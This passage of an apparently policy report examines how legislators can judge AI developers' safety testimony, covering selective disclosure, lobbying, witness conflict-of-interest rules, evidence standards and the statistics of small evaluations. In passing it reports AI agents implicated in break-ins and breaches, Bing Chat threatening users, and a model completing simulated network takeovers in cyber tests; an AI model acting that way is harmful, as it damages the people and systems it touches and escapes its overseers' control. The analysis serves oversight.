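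In the safeguards example, suppose there is only an even chance that the developer ran the test. Silence may now mean that there is no result, and legislators would still guess a score of 50 per cent for an untested model. Allowing for the possibility that the developer is hiding a low score brings their estimate down to about 41 per cent. A developer that scored 50 or more will therefore publish, but one that scored 10 or 30 will stay silent, because legislators will then assume a score higher than its real one.

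In the early summer of 2026, legislators did not know that OpenAI had any incidents to disclose, so they could not infer anything from the company's silence.

If a law required a named test on every large model, or made developers register each test before running it, legislators could again learn something from a developer's failure to report a result. A committee can get some of the same benefit by asking whether and when a developer ran a particular test. A rule that only requires companies to publish the results they have could backfire, because a company could avoid bad results by not testing. The company would also have no reason to search its old logs, as Anthropic did when it found its three break-ins.

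A company can also stay silent because it is unsure what its audience wants, which is the main subject of a CLS Blue Sky Blog post. A high score on a hacking test may attract a government customer but alarm a senator. If people don't agree on which results are good news, no company has a clear best result to publish first, and the unravelling may never start.

Many safety tests fall between the two models. Outsiders could in principle check a score, but they could not run the unreleased model behind most of the Hugging Face damage. Until outsiders can repeat a test or read its logs, a developer's score remains mostly an unverified claim, however precise it is.

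### Lobbying as help for allies

Lobbyists spend much of their time with legislators who already agree with them, which is odd if they are trying to change minds or buy votes. *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) cites a careful study of American farm bills, which found that farm groups had increased their contributions by only $180 per vote in 1985 and $130 in 1990. The paper also notes that congressional offices regularly seek out think tanks and public interest groups that have no campaign money to offer.

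"Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy" (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) argues that lobbying works like a grant. A legislator has to work hard to influence a bill, cares about several subjects and has too few staff for all of them. A lobbyist supplies policy analysis, political intelligence and labour to a legislator who already shares the aims of the lobbyist's group. The legislator then does more on that subject without changing their mind.

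Accurate evidence about safety testing can still tilt a law when one side gets more help using it. Suppose one senator wants light rules and another wants strict ones, and neither has an aide who understands agent monitoring. A developer can give the first senator a draft amendment, accurate test results and the help of a team of engineers. The second senator may get two pages and a phone call from a university group. The first senator can do far more with this help, even though both senators were helped honestly.

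Developers can gain influence when legislators depend on their engineers for expertise. Researchers who look for changed votes would miss this influence, and rules against false statements wouldn't prevent it. Public money for committee staff would address it more directly, because legislators with their own experts would depend less on those engineers.

Hall and Deardorff think lobbyists persuade legislators relatively rarely, partly because legislators have so many other sources. That reason is weaker for frontier AI than for farm policy. A senator can hear about crop prices from farmers at home, but the developer may be the only source on an internal test of an unreleased model. Persuasion therefore probably matters more in frontier AI policy than their theory would predict.

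### What studies of AI policy have found

Regulatory capture is the shaping of rules to serve the regulated industry instead of the public. According to *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026), the economist George Stigler concluded in his classic 1971 account that "regulation is acquired by the industry and designed and operated primarily for its benefit." Capture is hard to prove in a particular case, because a rule that suits a company may also be a good rule.

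In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) looked for industry influence in the language of six hearings on AI oversight. A Senate Judiciary subcommittee held them in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. Leach grouped witnesses' and senators' statements by theme and found three ideas that industry witnesses often expressed and senators shared: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop it, and that American companies building it serve national values.

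Her best example is a caveat that was dropped between two hearings. Sam Altman told the first hearing that AI might one day help to cure cancer and fight climate change, but that current systems couldn't do so yet. At the second hearing the chair, Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses" without that caveat. When legislators repeat a developer's forecast without its conditions, they can end up more confident in it than the developer is.

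Other examples give less support to the claim that senators took their ideas from companies. Leach pairs a remark by William Dally of the chipmaker Nvidia, that the AI genie was out of the bottle, with Senator Cory Booker's use of the same image, but Booker spoke at the first hearing and Dally at the third. She also writes that the participants overwhelmingly represented the technology industry, but her own list puts ten of the 21 witnesses in that category, including Gary Marcus and Yoshua Bengio, who had both called for a pause in AI development. Leach did the coding alone and chose representative quotations instead of counting how often each idea appeared. Her study shows that senators and companies shared a vocabulary, but it doesn't show which group took it from the other.

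Appeals to the national interest have continued. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes a March 2025 submission to the US government in which OpenAI warned of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". Abiri argues that companies and politicians use the race with China to argue against safety rules. He replies that any lead won in such a race would be short, because the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine per cent to two in 13 months. Legislators can at least check a claim of that kind, unlike an appeal to American values.

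Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, measured the evidence that organisations gave in written responses to 40 requests for comment on AI from ten US federal agencies. After removing short comments, attachments and duplicates from mass campaigns, they had 2,664 comments. They used a language model to extract the citations and checked its output against 101 comments annotated by hand.

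Businesses cited fewer sources than every other group except individuals. In comments of equal length, universities cited 2.4 times as many sources as businesses, civil society groups 2.3 times and trade associations 1.7 times. The gap was widest for research articles, which universities cited at about eight times the business rate. Trade associations cited legal sources at more than three times the business rate, so companies may leave legal arguments to the associations that represent them.

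About half of business comments cited something from the same organisation, a share not reliably different from that of other groups. The researchers had expected businesses to rely more on their own work, as an earlier study of the food industry had found. Across all groups, 38 organisations produced 55 per cent of the citations to an organisation's own work, and 13 of them were civil society groups. Businesses did stand out for citing their own papers that had not been peer reviewed. These made up 64 per cent of their citations to their own research, compared with 38 per cent for universities.

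Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone offer little evidence that companies overwhelm regulators with technical information. That seems fair, but the study probably misses some of what developers supply. It classifies company blog posts and many technical reports as websites, so a link to a system card could be counted with news stories, and it leaves out attached reports. The comments also went to agencies, not legislatures, and the researchers could not measure whether anyone acted on them. Earlier research they cite found that businesses had disproportionate influence on final federal rules, so a company may not need to cite many sources to affect a rule.

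Companies may also prefer to make their case elsewhere. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how industry gains influence. Fifteen described agenda-setting (deciding what the debate is about), and 13 described direct advocacy. Ten mentioned influence over academic research, and nine said companies manage information, such as by choosing what to reveal or withhold. The experts mainly feared that regulatory capture would lead to weak rules or none. Seventeen interviews can show which channels experts worry about, but not how often companies use them or whether they work.

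### Private lobbying and election money

A company may describe the same law differently in public and in private. In June 2023 *Time* magazine published documents it had obtained from the European Commission about OpenAI's lobbying on the EU's AI Act. In a paper sent to officials in September 2022, OpenAI had argued that GPT-3, its main language model at the time, was not in itself a high-risk system, although people could use it in high-risk ways. The Act placed heavy duties on systems with that label. Altman had spent the spring of 2023 publicly calling for regulation, including a licensing agency in the United States.

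The two positions don't strictly contradict each other, since a company can want licences for powerful future models and still think that a law misclassifies its present one. OpenAI also said that EU policymakers had asked for its views. But a legislator who heard only the public statements would have wrongly expected OpenAI to support strict treatment of general-purpose models. The paper became public nine months after OpenAI sent it, because a journalist asked the Commission for it. Publishing such papers when they arrive would let legislators compare them with testimony while they can still amend a bill.

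Some people in the industry also try to influence who writes the laws. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a political committee with more than $100 million in commitments. The group wants light national rules instead of separate state laws. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress in 2026. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group, Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

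Hall and Deardorff doubted that campaign money bought much, but they were writing about direct contributions, most of them under $1,000. A $100 million campaign fund can help remove a legislator who sponsors a safety bill and make colleagues more hesitant to sponsor the next one. This changes the audience for safety evidence, even though the evidence stays the same. The effect is hard to measure because there is no record of the bills that nervous legislators never introduce.

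The spending on both sides shows that developers don't share one political interest. But Anthropic's donation doesn't make its testimony neutral. A company that has promoted itself as the careful developer may gain customers if the law requires care from everyone.

### A comparison with drug research

The best measurements of how a sponsor's interest affects evidence come from medicine. The Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh and colleagues, 2017) combined 75 papers that compared company-funded studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The company-funded ones were 27 per cent more likely to report that the product worked and 34 per cent more likely to reach a favourable conclusion. Differences in study quality, as measured by standard checks, did not explain these results.

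Selective publication can make the public evidence look more favourable than the full evidence. Turner and colleagues (2008) compared 74 antidepressant trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) with what appeared in medical journals. The FDA had judged 38 of the trials positive, and 37 of those appeared in journals. Of the other 36 trials, 22 never appeared, and 11 appeared in a form that made the result look positive. As a result, 94 per cent of the published trials looked positive, whereas the FDA had judged only 51 per cent of all the trials positive.

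The doctors were in the position Dye's theory describes, since they couldn't hold a missing trial against a company if they didn't know it had taken place. The FDA knew about the trials because companies had to register them. This is the strongest practical argument for a register of AI safety tests.

The 27 per cent figure from medicine cannot be applied to AI. Companies may fund trials of drugs that already look promising, so some of the difference may reflect better products rather than bias. Drug trials also follow agreed methods, which many AI safety tests lack. Above all, Lundh and colleagues could compare company-funded research with independent research on similar products, but an unreleased AI model often has no independent research to compare. The bias in AI could be smaller than in medicine or much larger. The incentives also differ, because a drug company nearly always wants a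 trial to succeed, while an AI developer may profit from showing that its model can do something dangerous.

### When companies argue against their own interest

Developers sometimes ask for laws that would bind them, or disclose failures that embarrass them. A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare draws a distinction that helps in weighing such acts, between cheap talk and signalling, in which someone conveys information by taking an action that requires them to give something up. A statement that safety comes first is cheap talk. OpenAI gave up sales when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, so that decision was a signal, and it is better evidence of the company's concern than anything its witnesses said about it.

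OpenAI's disclosures also differ on this test. Its admission about Hugging Face came after the victim had announced the attack, so the truth might have come out anyway. Its email to the Australian government about the Medicare breach went further against its own interests, because the breach might otherwise have stayed unknown. The email came late, but a company that cared only about its reputation would probably not have sent it.

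Developers' motives are harder to judge when they ask for regulation. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported some binding rules before British MPs in October 2026. Sceptics think large companies want rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow. Dickinson argues more generally that the benefits of a badly designed rule go to a few large companies, which therefore work hard to shape it, while the costs are spread across a public that hardly notices. He expects laws written for a particular technology to entrench the companies that already dominate it, and would rather rely on general law, such as claims for negligence and fraud.

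His warning applies even when a company is sincere, because an honest request can still produce a rule that shuts out competitors. But general law also has a weakness, because a negligence claim normally needs someone who has suffered harm and can find out who caused it. Hugging Face could not find that out on its own.

The record only partly fits the sceptics' theory that large AI companies support regulation to hurt start-ups. In the first hearing that Leach studied, Altman said a new law should not stop innovation by smaller companies, open-source projects and researchers. Leach reads this as large-company rhetoric about small business. But California's SB 53 later applied its heaviest duties only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A company that mainly wanted to hurt start-ups would have fought that exemption. The law still covers such a company's closest large rivals,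 so a commercial advantage is still possible.

Companies also find it easier to agree on the need for a law than on its text. In September 2026, days after the heads of several developers seemed to unite behind regulation, Gold and Wu (2026) reported in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* that OpenAI was the strongest supporter of bipartisan talks in the Senate Commerce Committee. Anthropic, Democrats and AI safety groups feared that those talks would let the industry police itself. OpenAI had called for mandatory rules that same month. In 2024, developers' letters on California's SB 1047 showed a similar gap between principle and text.

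OpenAI may have thought that a modest bill was more likely to pass than a strict one. It may also have wanted a national law to replace tougher state laws. Anthropic's objections could likewise be sincere or commercial. A committee can learn more by asking each company which clauses it accepts, which it would remove, and how much it estimates each would cost it. A company that wants credit for supporting regulation then has to commit to specific clauses.

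Legislators should be more suspicious that a developer wants to burden its rivals when it supports licensing than when it supports incident reporting. Under licensing, a newcomer would have to pay for the process before it could sell anything. Under incident reporting, a small developer with few incidents would have little to file, while OpenAI, which has already disclosed many incidents involving its agents, would probably file the most.

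## Whether disclosure rules catch conflicts of interest

Legislators can allow for a witness's bias only if they know what might be causing it. They can infer this from an OpenAI executive's job title, but they are much less likely to know that a professor owns shares in a developer or that a campaign group depends on a single donor who fears AI. Either could create a conflict of interest, a stake that could bias what a witness says or how an adviser judges it.

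The US House of Representatives requires private witnesses to disclose some of their interests in writing. But the rule mainly covers money from governments, and most funding for frontier AI comes from companies and investors.

### The Truth in Testimony rule

The House's Truth in Testimony rule applies to anyone who testifies in a nongovernmental capacity. According to the Congressional Research Service, the current text requires witnesses to submit a curriculum vitae and list federal grants and contracts from the past 36 months that relate to the hearing's subject. They must also list related grants, contracts and payments from foreign governments. Each entry gives the amount and its source or country of origin. The list must include money that went to any organisation the witness represents.

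Witnesses must also disclose whether they are a fiduciary of any organisation with an interest in the subject. A fiduciary has a duty to act in the organisation's interests. The rule's examples are directors, officers and advisers.

The committee should publish these disclosures at least 24 hours before the witness appears, if practicable, and must publish them within a day afterwards. Disclosures published after the appearance come too late for members who want to question the witness about an interest.

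The rule does not cover shares, stock options, company grants, charitable donations or free use of a developer's models. An engineer who left OpenAI with $2 million in shares and has received no government money could truthfully disclose nothing beyond a CV. Members would see that the engineer used to work at OpenAI, but not that the engineer would still lose money if a law reduced the company's value.

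House committees can fix this themselves, because they may adopt stricter disclosure rules than the House's own. The Natural Resources Committee already makes private witnesses disclose lawsuits involving the federal government, and the Foreign Affairs Committee asks witnesses about foreign government money they are still negotiating. A committee considering an AI bill could add a question about shares and company funding.

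The Senate's standing rules contain no equivalent, although a committee can ask for disclosures and senators can question witnesses. At the May 2023 hearing, Sam Altman said he had no equity in OpenAI, but only because Senator John Kennedy asked about his pay.

### What the filed forms left out

*Foreign Influence at the Witness Table?*, by the American watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), examines how the House rule worked in practice. It reviews forms from private witnesses who appeared before three House committees between 2016 and 2018. About 10 per cent of witnesses at the Foreign Affairs Committee and 26 per cent at Appropriations had not filed a form. At Armed Services, POGO could find no public form for about 77 per cent. That committee admitted it had not posted every form it received, so some of those witnesses had probably complied.

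Filed forms could also reveal very little, because witnesses decided for themselves which funding was "related" to the hearing. None of the witnesses from the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, reported related foreign funding, but the council's annual report listed more than a dozen foreign governments and state-owned companies as major donors, including the United Arab Emirates, which gave at least $1 million in 2017. POGO did not show that this money changed anyone's testimony, and the think tanks said they were independent of their donors.

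Witnesses could also leave out their employer's funding by testifying as individuals. A spokesman for the House Rules Committee told POGO that whether they could do this depended on the wording of the invitation. A witness could therefore use a think tank's name and reputation without disclosing who funded the think tank. POGO found no penalty for breaking the rule beyond possible criticism on the House floor.

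The House added the question about fiduciary roles in January 2021. *Rules Package Closes Witness Conflicts Loophole* (Shaw, 2021) describes how Michèle Flournoy, a former Pentagon official, urged Congress to keep investing in NATO. Her form did not mention that she was a director of Booz Allen Hamilton, a contractor for a NATO agency. Another former official, Robert Work, testified about military uses of AI while on the board of Raytheon, which had AI-related defence contracts. The committee had not posted his form, so outsiders could not tell whether he had disclosed his board seat.

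The 2021 change covers directors like Flournoy even when they testify as individuals, but it does not cover ordinary employees, who can still omit their employer's government funding if the committee invites them in a personal capacity. The change also does not require directors to disclose what an organisation pays them or how many of its shares they own.

### What UK committees ask

House of Commons committees have no standard form on which witnesses must list grants or shares. What witnesses disclose depends largely on how the chair introduces them and what members ask. When Matt Clifford gave evidence about the AI safety summit in November 2023, the committee chair mentioned two of his posts but not what he owned, according to the UK Parliament transcript. He was chief executive of Entrepreneur First, which helps people build technology start-ups and find investors, and chair of the Advanced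 Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds high-risk science.

The House of Lords expects witnesses to declare relevant interests, but leaves them to judge what is relevant. Commons committees record their specialist advisers' declarations in the formal minutes, so a reader of the final report could easily miss them.

MPs have stricter duties than witnesses. They must register a shareholding if it is worth more than £70,000 or exceeds 15 per cent of a company, and declare smaller interests when these are relevant to a committee's work. An MP with £100,000 of shares in a chipmaker must make them public, but a witness with £1 million of shares may not have to mention them. Members of Congress also file public lists of their assets, including most holdings worth more than $1,000. Both legislatures could reasonably ask expert witnesses to disclose part of what their own members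 must.

### Whom the lobbying registers miss

Lobbying registers cover some influence outside hearings. In the United States, the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 applies to companies' own staff as well as hired lobbyists. But people generally count as lobbyists only if lobbying takes up at least a fifth of their working time for a client over three months. A developer's engineer who briefs congressional staff once a month would not qualify. The Act also excludes testimony to committees and written replies to officials who ask for specific information.

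Companies report their spending and the subjects they lobbied on every quarter, but don't have to name the legislators they met or publish the material they gave them. In 2026 Anthropic shared a draft federal AI safety bill with a few congressional offices. The public learned of it because somebody gave a version to the press. thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* reproduces the response of Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team and said policymakers had wanted to see what Anthropic's proposals would look like as a bill. The lobbying register would not have contained the draft even if everyone had followed the rules.

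Britain's statutory register is much narrower. It covers only consultants who contact ministers or the most senior civil servants on behalf of clients. A developer's own employees don't have to register, and neither does a consultant who speaks only to MPs or committee staff.

The EU's Transparency Register covers company staff, consultants, campaign groups and think tanks, and groups must register before they can have many kinds of meeting with EU officials and members of the European Parliament. Non-commercial groups must also name any funder that provides more than 10 per cent of their budget and more than €10,000. The main gap is that the register does not cover lobbying of national governments, which also vote on most EU laws. The entries are also largely self-reported.

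An American developer can employ someone to lobby the British government without that person appearing in the US, British or EU lobbying register. The US register covers contacts with American officials, the British register leaves out companies' own employees, and the EU register does not cover lobbying of the British government.

### Matt Clifford's two jobs

Clifford, who had been the prime minister's AI adviser and had written the government's AI strategy, took a job of this kind in September 2026. *Matt Clifford quits ARIA* (Stan, 2026) reports that he joined Anthropic as managing director of international affairs, responsible for its dealings with governments outside North America. He planned to continue as ARIA's chair. Stan also cites a report that ARIA has a commercial licence with Anthropic.

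Chi Onwurah, chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to the AI minister on 4 September, two days after the announcement. In the letter, published by the House of Commons, she called the arrangement "a clear conflict of interest", because ARIA spends public money on research, much of which involves AI. She asked what assessment officials had made before agreeing to it, and how they would protect ARIA's independence and the commercial information it held. She also asked whether the government would ever consider a conflict too serious to manage through recusal (staying out of particular decisions).

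Clifford decided to resign on 6 September and announced it the next day. He said he did not want the new job to become "a distraction from Aria's incredible work" (Times Higher Education, *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role*, 2026). The Guardian reported that pressure from senior MPs had forced him out. Anthropic had previously said the two jobs would not conflict (Figueiredo, *UK research agency chair to step down amid concerns over Anthropic role*, 2026).

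A second committee, the Business and Trade Committee, then wrote to the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds. In *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* (2026), Liam Byrne asked whether the government would publish its assessments and advice. He also complained that the department had not told his committee, which was responsible for scrutinising it, about the resignation.

The science minister replied to Onwurah on 18 September. McDonald (2026) wrote that officials had learned of the planned job on 31 July and assessed it under the code of conduct for board members of public bodies. In August they agreed safeguards with the department's top civil servant. Clifford would stay out of decisions that might benefit Anthropic and could not use information from ARIA to help the company.

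McDonald let Clifford stay until 6 November while the department looked for a successor, but set further conditions. ARIA could not agree any partnerships with Anthropic during that time, and had to report to the department every fortnight on how it was using the safeguards. McDonald also ordered a review of how the department handles conflicts of interest. But he did not enclose the original assessment or answer Onwurah's question about when recusal would not be enough.

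Clifford had not hidden the job from officials, who knew about it for 33 days before the public did and thought the safeguards adequate. He decided to resign four days after the announcement. This suggests that officials misjudged how the arrangement would look to MPs, but it doesn't prove that they were wrong about the risk, and nothing in the letters suggests that he misused his position. Publishing the assessment along with the appointment would have let MPs criticise the reasoning instead of having to ask for it.

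The government can publish this kind of reasoning; the official advice on a post for Rishi Sunak, the former prime minister, is public. The *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC* explains that he last had access to government information 14 months earlier, and that his new role would not include advising on specific UK policy matters. It also acknowledges that it is hard to show that everything he knew was out of date. Clifford would have had no such gap, because he planned to do both jobs at once.

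### The same test for researchers and campaigners

MPs objected to Clifford's arrangement because a company with an interest in ARIA's decisions would be paying the agency's chair. Outside researchers can have similar ties to developers. The researchers who investigated OpenAI's agents disclosed the computing credits that the company had given them, but the House form would not have required them to do so if they had testified. Credits can matter even if they can't be spent on anything else, because a university group that depends on them may fear losing access, as AISI might.

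Consulting is harder to classify. The House rule covers an "advisor" with a fiduciary role, but a professor who reviews a safety plan for $20,000 may consider this a one-off service. The professor would then have nothing to report, even while hoping for more work from the same company.

Former employees who hold shares in their old company usually have a reason to play down problems, but they could also gain from a law that burdened the company's rivals. Members therefore need to know which company's shares a witness holds and roughly how much they are worth.

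Charitable funders can also have strong views about AI. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is one of the largest funders of work on AI risk. Its main donor, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was also an early investor in Anthropic. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for fellows who worked on AI policy in congressional offices. Critics thought this gave a funder worried about extreme risks too much influence over staff who help write laws.

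Such a funder can tilt the debate by helping people who already share its views, as Hall and Deardorff describe lobbyists doing. Naming the main donors and their share of a group's budget would help members notice this, but not decide which side was right.

Recusal works better for officials than for witnesses. Another ARIA board member can decide on a grant in Clifford's place, but a committee may have only one witness who has seen a particular test. The committee usually has to hear that witness, disclose the witness's interest and check the evidence.

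### Whether disclosure corrects for bias

A declared interest does not make evidence false. If a researcher with OpenAI funding publishes the code and data for a safety test, a critic can repeat the test and check the result regardless of who funded it. The interest matters more when a witness gives an opinion or describes an unpublished test, because legislators then have to rely on the witness's judgement. A declared interest also gives legislators a reason to ask what the witness chose not to study.

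Some readers discount good evidence when they learn who paid for it. In *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (2012), Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues gave 269 doctors summaries of invented drug trials. The doctors trusted company-funded trials less, even when the methods were rigorous. They were about half as willing to prescribe a drug when a company had funded the research as when the government had. Some extra suspicion was reasonable, given drug companies' record. But a legislator who judged AI safety evidence the same way could reject a careful test because a developer had paid for it, and accept a poor one from a campaign group.

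Disclosure can also make the evidence worse. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) asked volunteers to estimate the value of coins in a jar, with help from advisers who had a better view. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was too high. These advisers exaggerated more when the volunteers knew about the incentive. The volunteers discounted the advice, but not enough, so disclosure made their estimates less accurate. The advisers may have felt that exaggerating was acceptable once the volunteers had been warned, or they may have expected the volunteers to discount whatever they said.

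In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) found that advisers who could choose whether to accept a conflict of interest were more likely to turn it down if they would have to disclose it. AI researchers could likewise turn down consulting work if they knew early enough that a committee would publish their fees. Disclosure is less likely to help with shares that a former employee already owns.

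Unlike the volunteers in the coin experiment, legislators can hear several witnesses, consult their staff and compare testimony with later events. But they can make good use of a disclosure only if it arrives before the hearing and they have someone else to ask. A committee that learns a witness owns shares should put the same technical question to an expert who doesn't, instead of guessing how far to trust the first answer.

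### A sample declaration

Suppose a committee wants to hear from Dr Carla Benn, an invented researcher who used to work for the developer Company B. She now runs Northgate Testing, an American nonprofit with a budget of $2 million a year. She plans to testify that Company B monitors its AI agents better than Company A does. The table compares her full declaration with what the House rule and the EU register would require her to reveal. The EU column assumes that Northgate also lobbies in Brussels.

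| Dr Benn's declaration | US House, if she represents Northgate | US House, if she testifies as an individual | EU register |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director of Northgate, salary $180,000 | Role only | Role only | Role only |
| $400,000 federal grant to Northgate for research on monitoring agents | Amount and source | Probably nothing | Funder and amount |
| $150,000 from the British government to Northgate for the same research | Amount and country | Probably nothing | Type of funding, but not necessarily the funder |
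| $900,000 from a foundation concerned about AI risk | Nothing | Nothing | Funder and amount |
| $100,000 in free model use from Company A | Nothing | Nothing | Probably nothing specific |
| $1.5 million in Company B shares | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| $30,000 for reviewing Company B's safety plan last year | Nothing, unless this made her a fiduciary | Nothing, unless this made her a fiduciary | Nothing |

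Neither the US House rule nor the EU register would reveal Dr Benn's shares, the interest most relevant to her testimony. The US Senate and the House of Commons would not routinely require any of this information. A Lords committee would expect her to declare relevant interests, which should include the shares, but it might not learn their value. The British lobbying register would not cover her. The American one would cover Northgate only if its staff did enough lobbying, and even then it would not normally list Northgate's donors.

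Any of these committees could get the missing information by asking her in writing, a week before the hearing, who paid for her work and which AI companies she has a financial stake in.

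## How strong a safety claim must be before lawmakers rely on it

Even if Dr Benn declared every interest, the committee would have to decide whether her comparison of two companies' monitors was strong enough to justify a law. Researchers disagree about how strong such evidence should be. Some want convincing evidence of a danger before lawmakers restrict AI developers. Others reply that the developers hold most of the evidence and would benefit from the delay.

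### The dispute over evidence-based policy

In 2024 Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University and 16 co-authors called for AI policy based on scientific evidence. They wrote that lawmakers should require strong evidence of risk for "highly committal" policy. They also called for research on marginal risk, the danger AI adds beyond existing tools such as search engines. If a chatbot only repeats instructions that anyone can find in a library, restricting chatbots will prevent little harm. Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, also asked for rules based on "empirical evidence and science" when he vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill, that year.

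Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, replied that too high a standard makes the missing evidence harder to get. Companies choose which failures to explain. In February 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users, and Microsoft fixed the problem without publishing a report on the cause. Other harms are hard to measure in a laboratory, and there is no data on disasters that have never happened. Lawmakers who insist on proof will therefore wait longest for evidence about the dangers that companies have least reason to study, and may postpone the disclosure rules that would produce it.

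*Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) describes a similar circular problem in lawsuits over AI systems, where claims often fail before trial because plaintiffs need a company's records to produce the evidence they must show to obtain those records.

Casper and colleagues would treat substantive and process regulation differently. Substantive regulation limits what developers can do with their systems, while process regulation governs how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive and a nutrition label is process. Weak evidence can be a good reason to delay substantive regulation, but it is a reason to adopt process regulation sooner, because process regulation can produce the missing evidence. They list 15 measures that would do this, including registration of powerful models, risk assessments by outsiders, incident reports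 and protection for whistleblowers.

In July 2025, Bommasani and a larger group published a fuller version of their position in the journal *Science*, which was closer to the views of Casper and colleagues. Casper and colleagues had called the goals of the 2024 article "unworkably vague". Bommasani's group now proposed specific policies: testing before release, public disclosure of safety practices, monitoring of harm after release and legal protection for outside researchers. Both groups warn that tobacco and fossil fuel companies used demands for more evidence to delay regulation. A legislature could pass an incident-reporting law with the support of both groups.

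Bommasani's group and Casper's group still differ in emphasis. Bommasani's group wants lawmakers to concentrate on marginal risk and on measures that evidence already supports, such as better defences against ordinary cyberattacks. Casper's group thinks lawmakers should first make sure they will keep getting evidence, whatever the risk turns out to be.

Casper and colleagues' case is weakest on the burden to companies. They call the harm from wrongly making a company register a model "practically negligible", which is fair for a form but not for an outside assessment that delays a release by eight weeks. They answer that the large developers have already promised to do many of these things. Smaller companies have not, so a law would need to exempt them or give them help. Casper and colleagues deal better with the worry that disclosure will lead to stricter laws later. If it does, that will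 be because the evidence persuaded legislators, which is how evidence-based policy is supposed to work.

They also accuse five of the 2024 article's authors of hiding ties to AI companies. That October, its authors added a note that some affiliations were missing, but didn't say which. The *Science* version lists many company roles. The earlier omission was a real fault in an article about policy, but it doesn't show that the argument was wrong.

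Companies that call for evidence-based policy should expect legislators to ask them for evidence. Business comments to US agencies cite few sources, which Tran and colleagues think conflicts with the industry's own calls for evidence. But the businesses that commented may not be the ones that made those calls.

A stricter alternative would move the burden of proof to the people who promote a technology. *Regulating AI* (2026), a study of policy reports from US states, describes a version of the precautionary principle under which they must show that the technology's benefits justify its spread. Drug companies already have to show that a medicine works before they sell it, so the demand for proof delays the product rather than the law, unlike in the tobacco debate.

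### How to read three successes in ten

Legislators need to know which claims a test result can support, whoever carries the burden of proof. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a simulated attack on a company's network. The attack takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full control, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it. Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

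If a model succeeds in three of ten attempts, it would be a mistake to tell a committee that it succeeds 30 per cent of the time, because ten attempts are too few to establish the rate. The exact 95 per cent interval runs from about 7 to 65 per cent. If the true rate were 7 per cent, the model would succeed three or more times in only about one in 40 sets of ten attempts. If the true rate were 65 per cent, it would succeed three or fewer times about as rarely. Over many repeated experiments, intervals calculated this way contain the true rate at least 95 per cent of the time.

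AISI later tested a newer version of the same model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the newer version finished the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, which looks like a doubling.

| Result | Rate observed | Rates compatible with the result at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier Mythos Preview: 3 successes in 10 | 30% | 7% to 65% |
| Newer Mythos Preview: 6 successes in 10 | 60% | 26% to 88% |
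| Invented larger test: 30 successes in 100 | 30% | 21% to 40% |
| No failures in 50 | 0% | Up to 5.8% |
| No failures in 299 | 0% | Up to 1% |

The intervals for the two versions overlap a great deal, but overlap alone doesn't prove that the versions are equally capable, so a direct comparison is better. If they were equally capable and had nine successes in 20 attempts between them, chance would produce a gap at least this wide about 37 per cent of the time. A witness who cited only these two results as proof of rapid progress would be overclaiming. AISI also had evidence from a second simulated attack, which the newer version finished and the earlier one could not.

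Many published error bars are too narrow for tests this small. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, explain that the usual formula assumes a large sample. If a model fails all ten questions on a test, the formula gives a margin of error of zero, which wrongly implies that the model could never succeed. In their simulations with 100 questions, intervals labelled 95 per cent contained the true score only 92.5 per cent of the time. They recommend other methods, including the Wilson interval, which gives 11 to 60 per cent for three successes in ten. The exact interval is wider than it needs to be, so it is a cautious choice for a legislature.

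### When a test finds no failures

Developers often report that a safeguard never failed. Suppose it held in all 50 trials. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of 50 clean trials is (1 − *p*)⁵⁰. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives the highest rate that the result leaves open:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) = 0.058, or almost 6 per cent

*R-BED* (2026) uses the same formula to calculate that a tester needs 29 trials without a failure to rule out a failure rate of 10 per cent, 299 to rule out 1 per cent and 2,995 to rule out 0.1 per cent. Ruling out a rate one-tenth as high therefore takes about ten times as many trials.

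Rare failures are easy to miss in testing. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) shows that 50 trials will miss a one-in-a-thousand failure about 95 per cent of the time. If customers use the model for a million tasks a day, that failure will happen about 1,000 times a day. Casper and colleagues note that the space shuttle *Challenger* completed nine flights before it broke apart in 1986. Nine flights without such a failure rule out only failure rates above 28 per cent.

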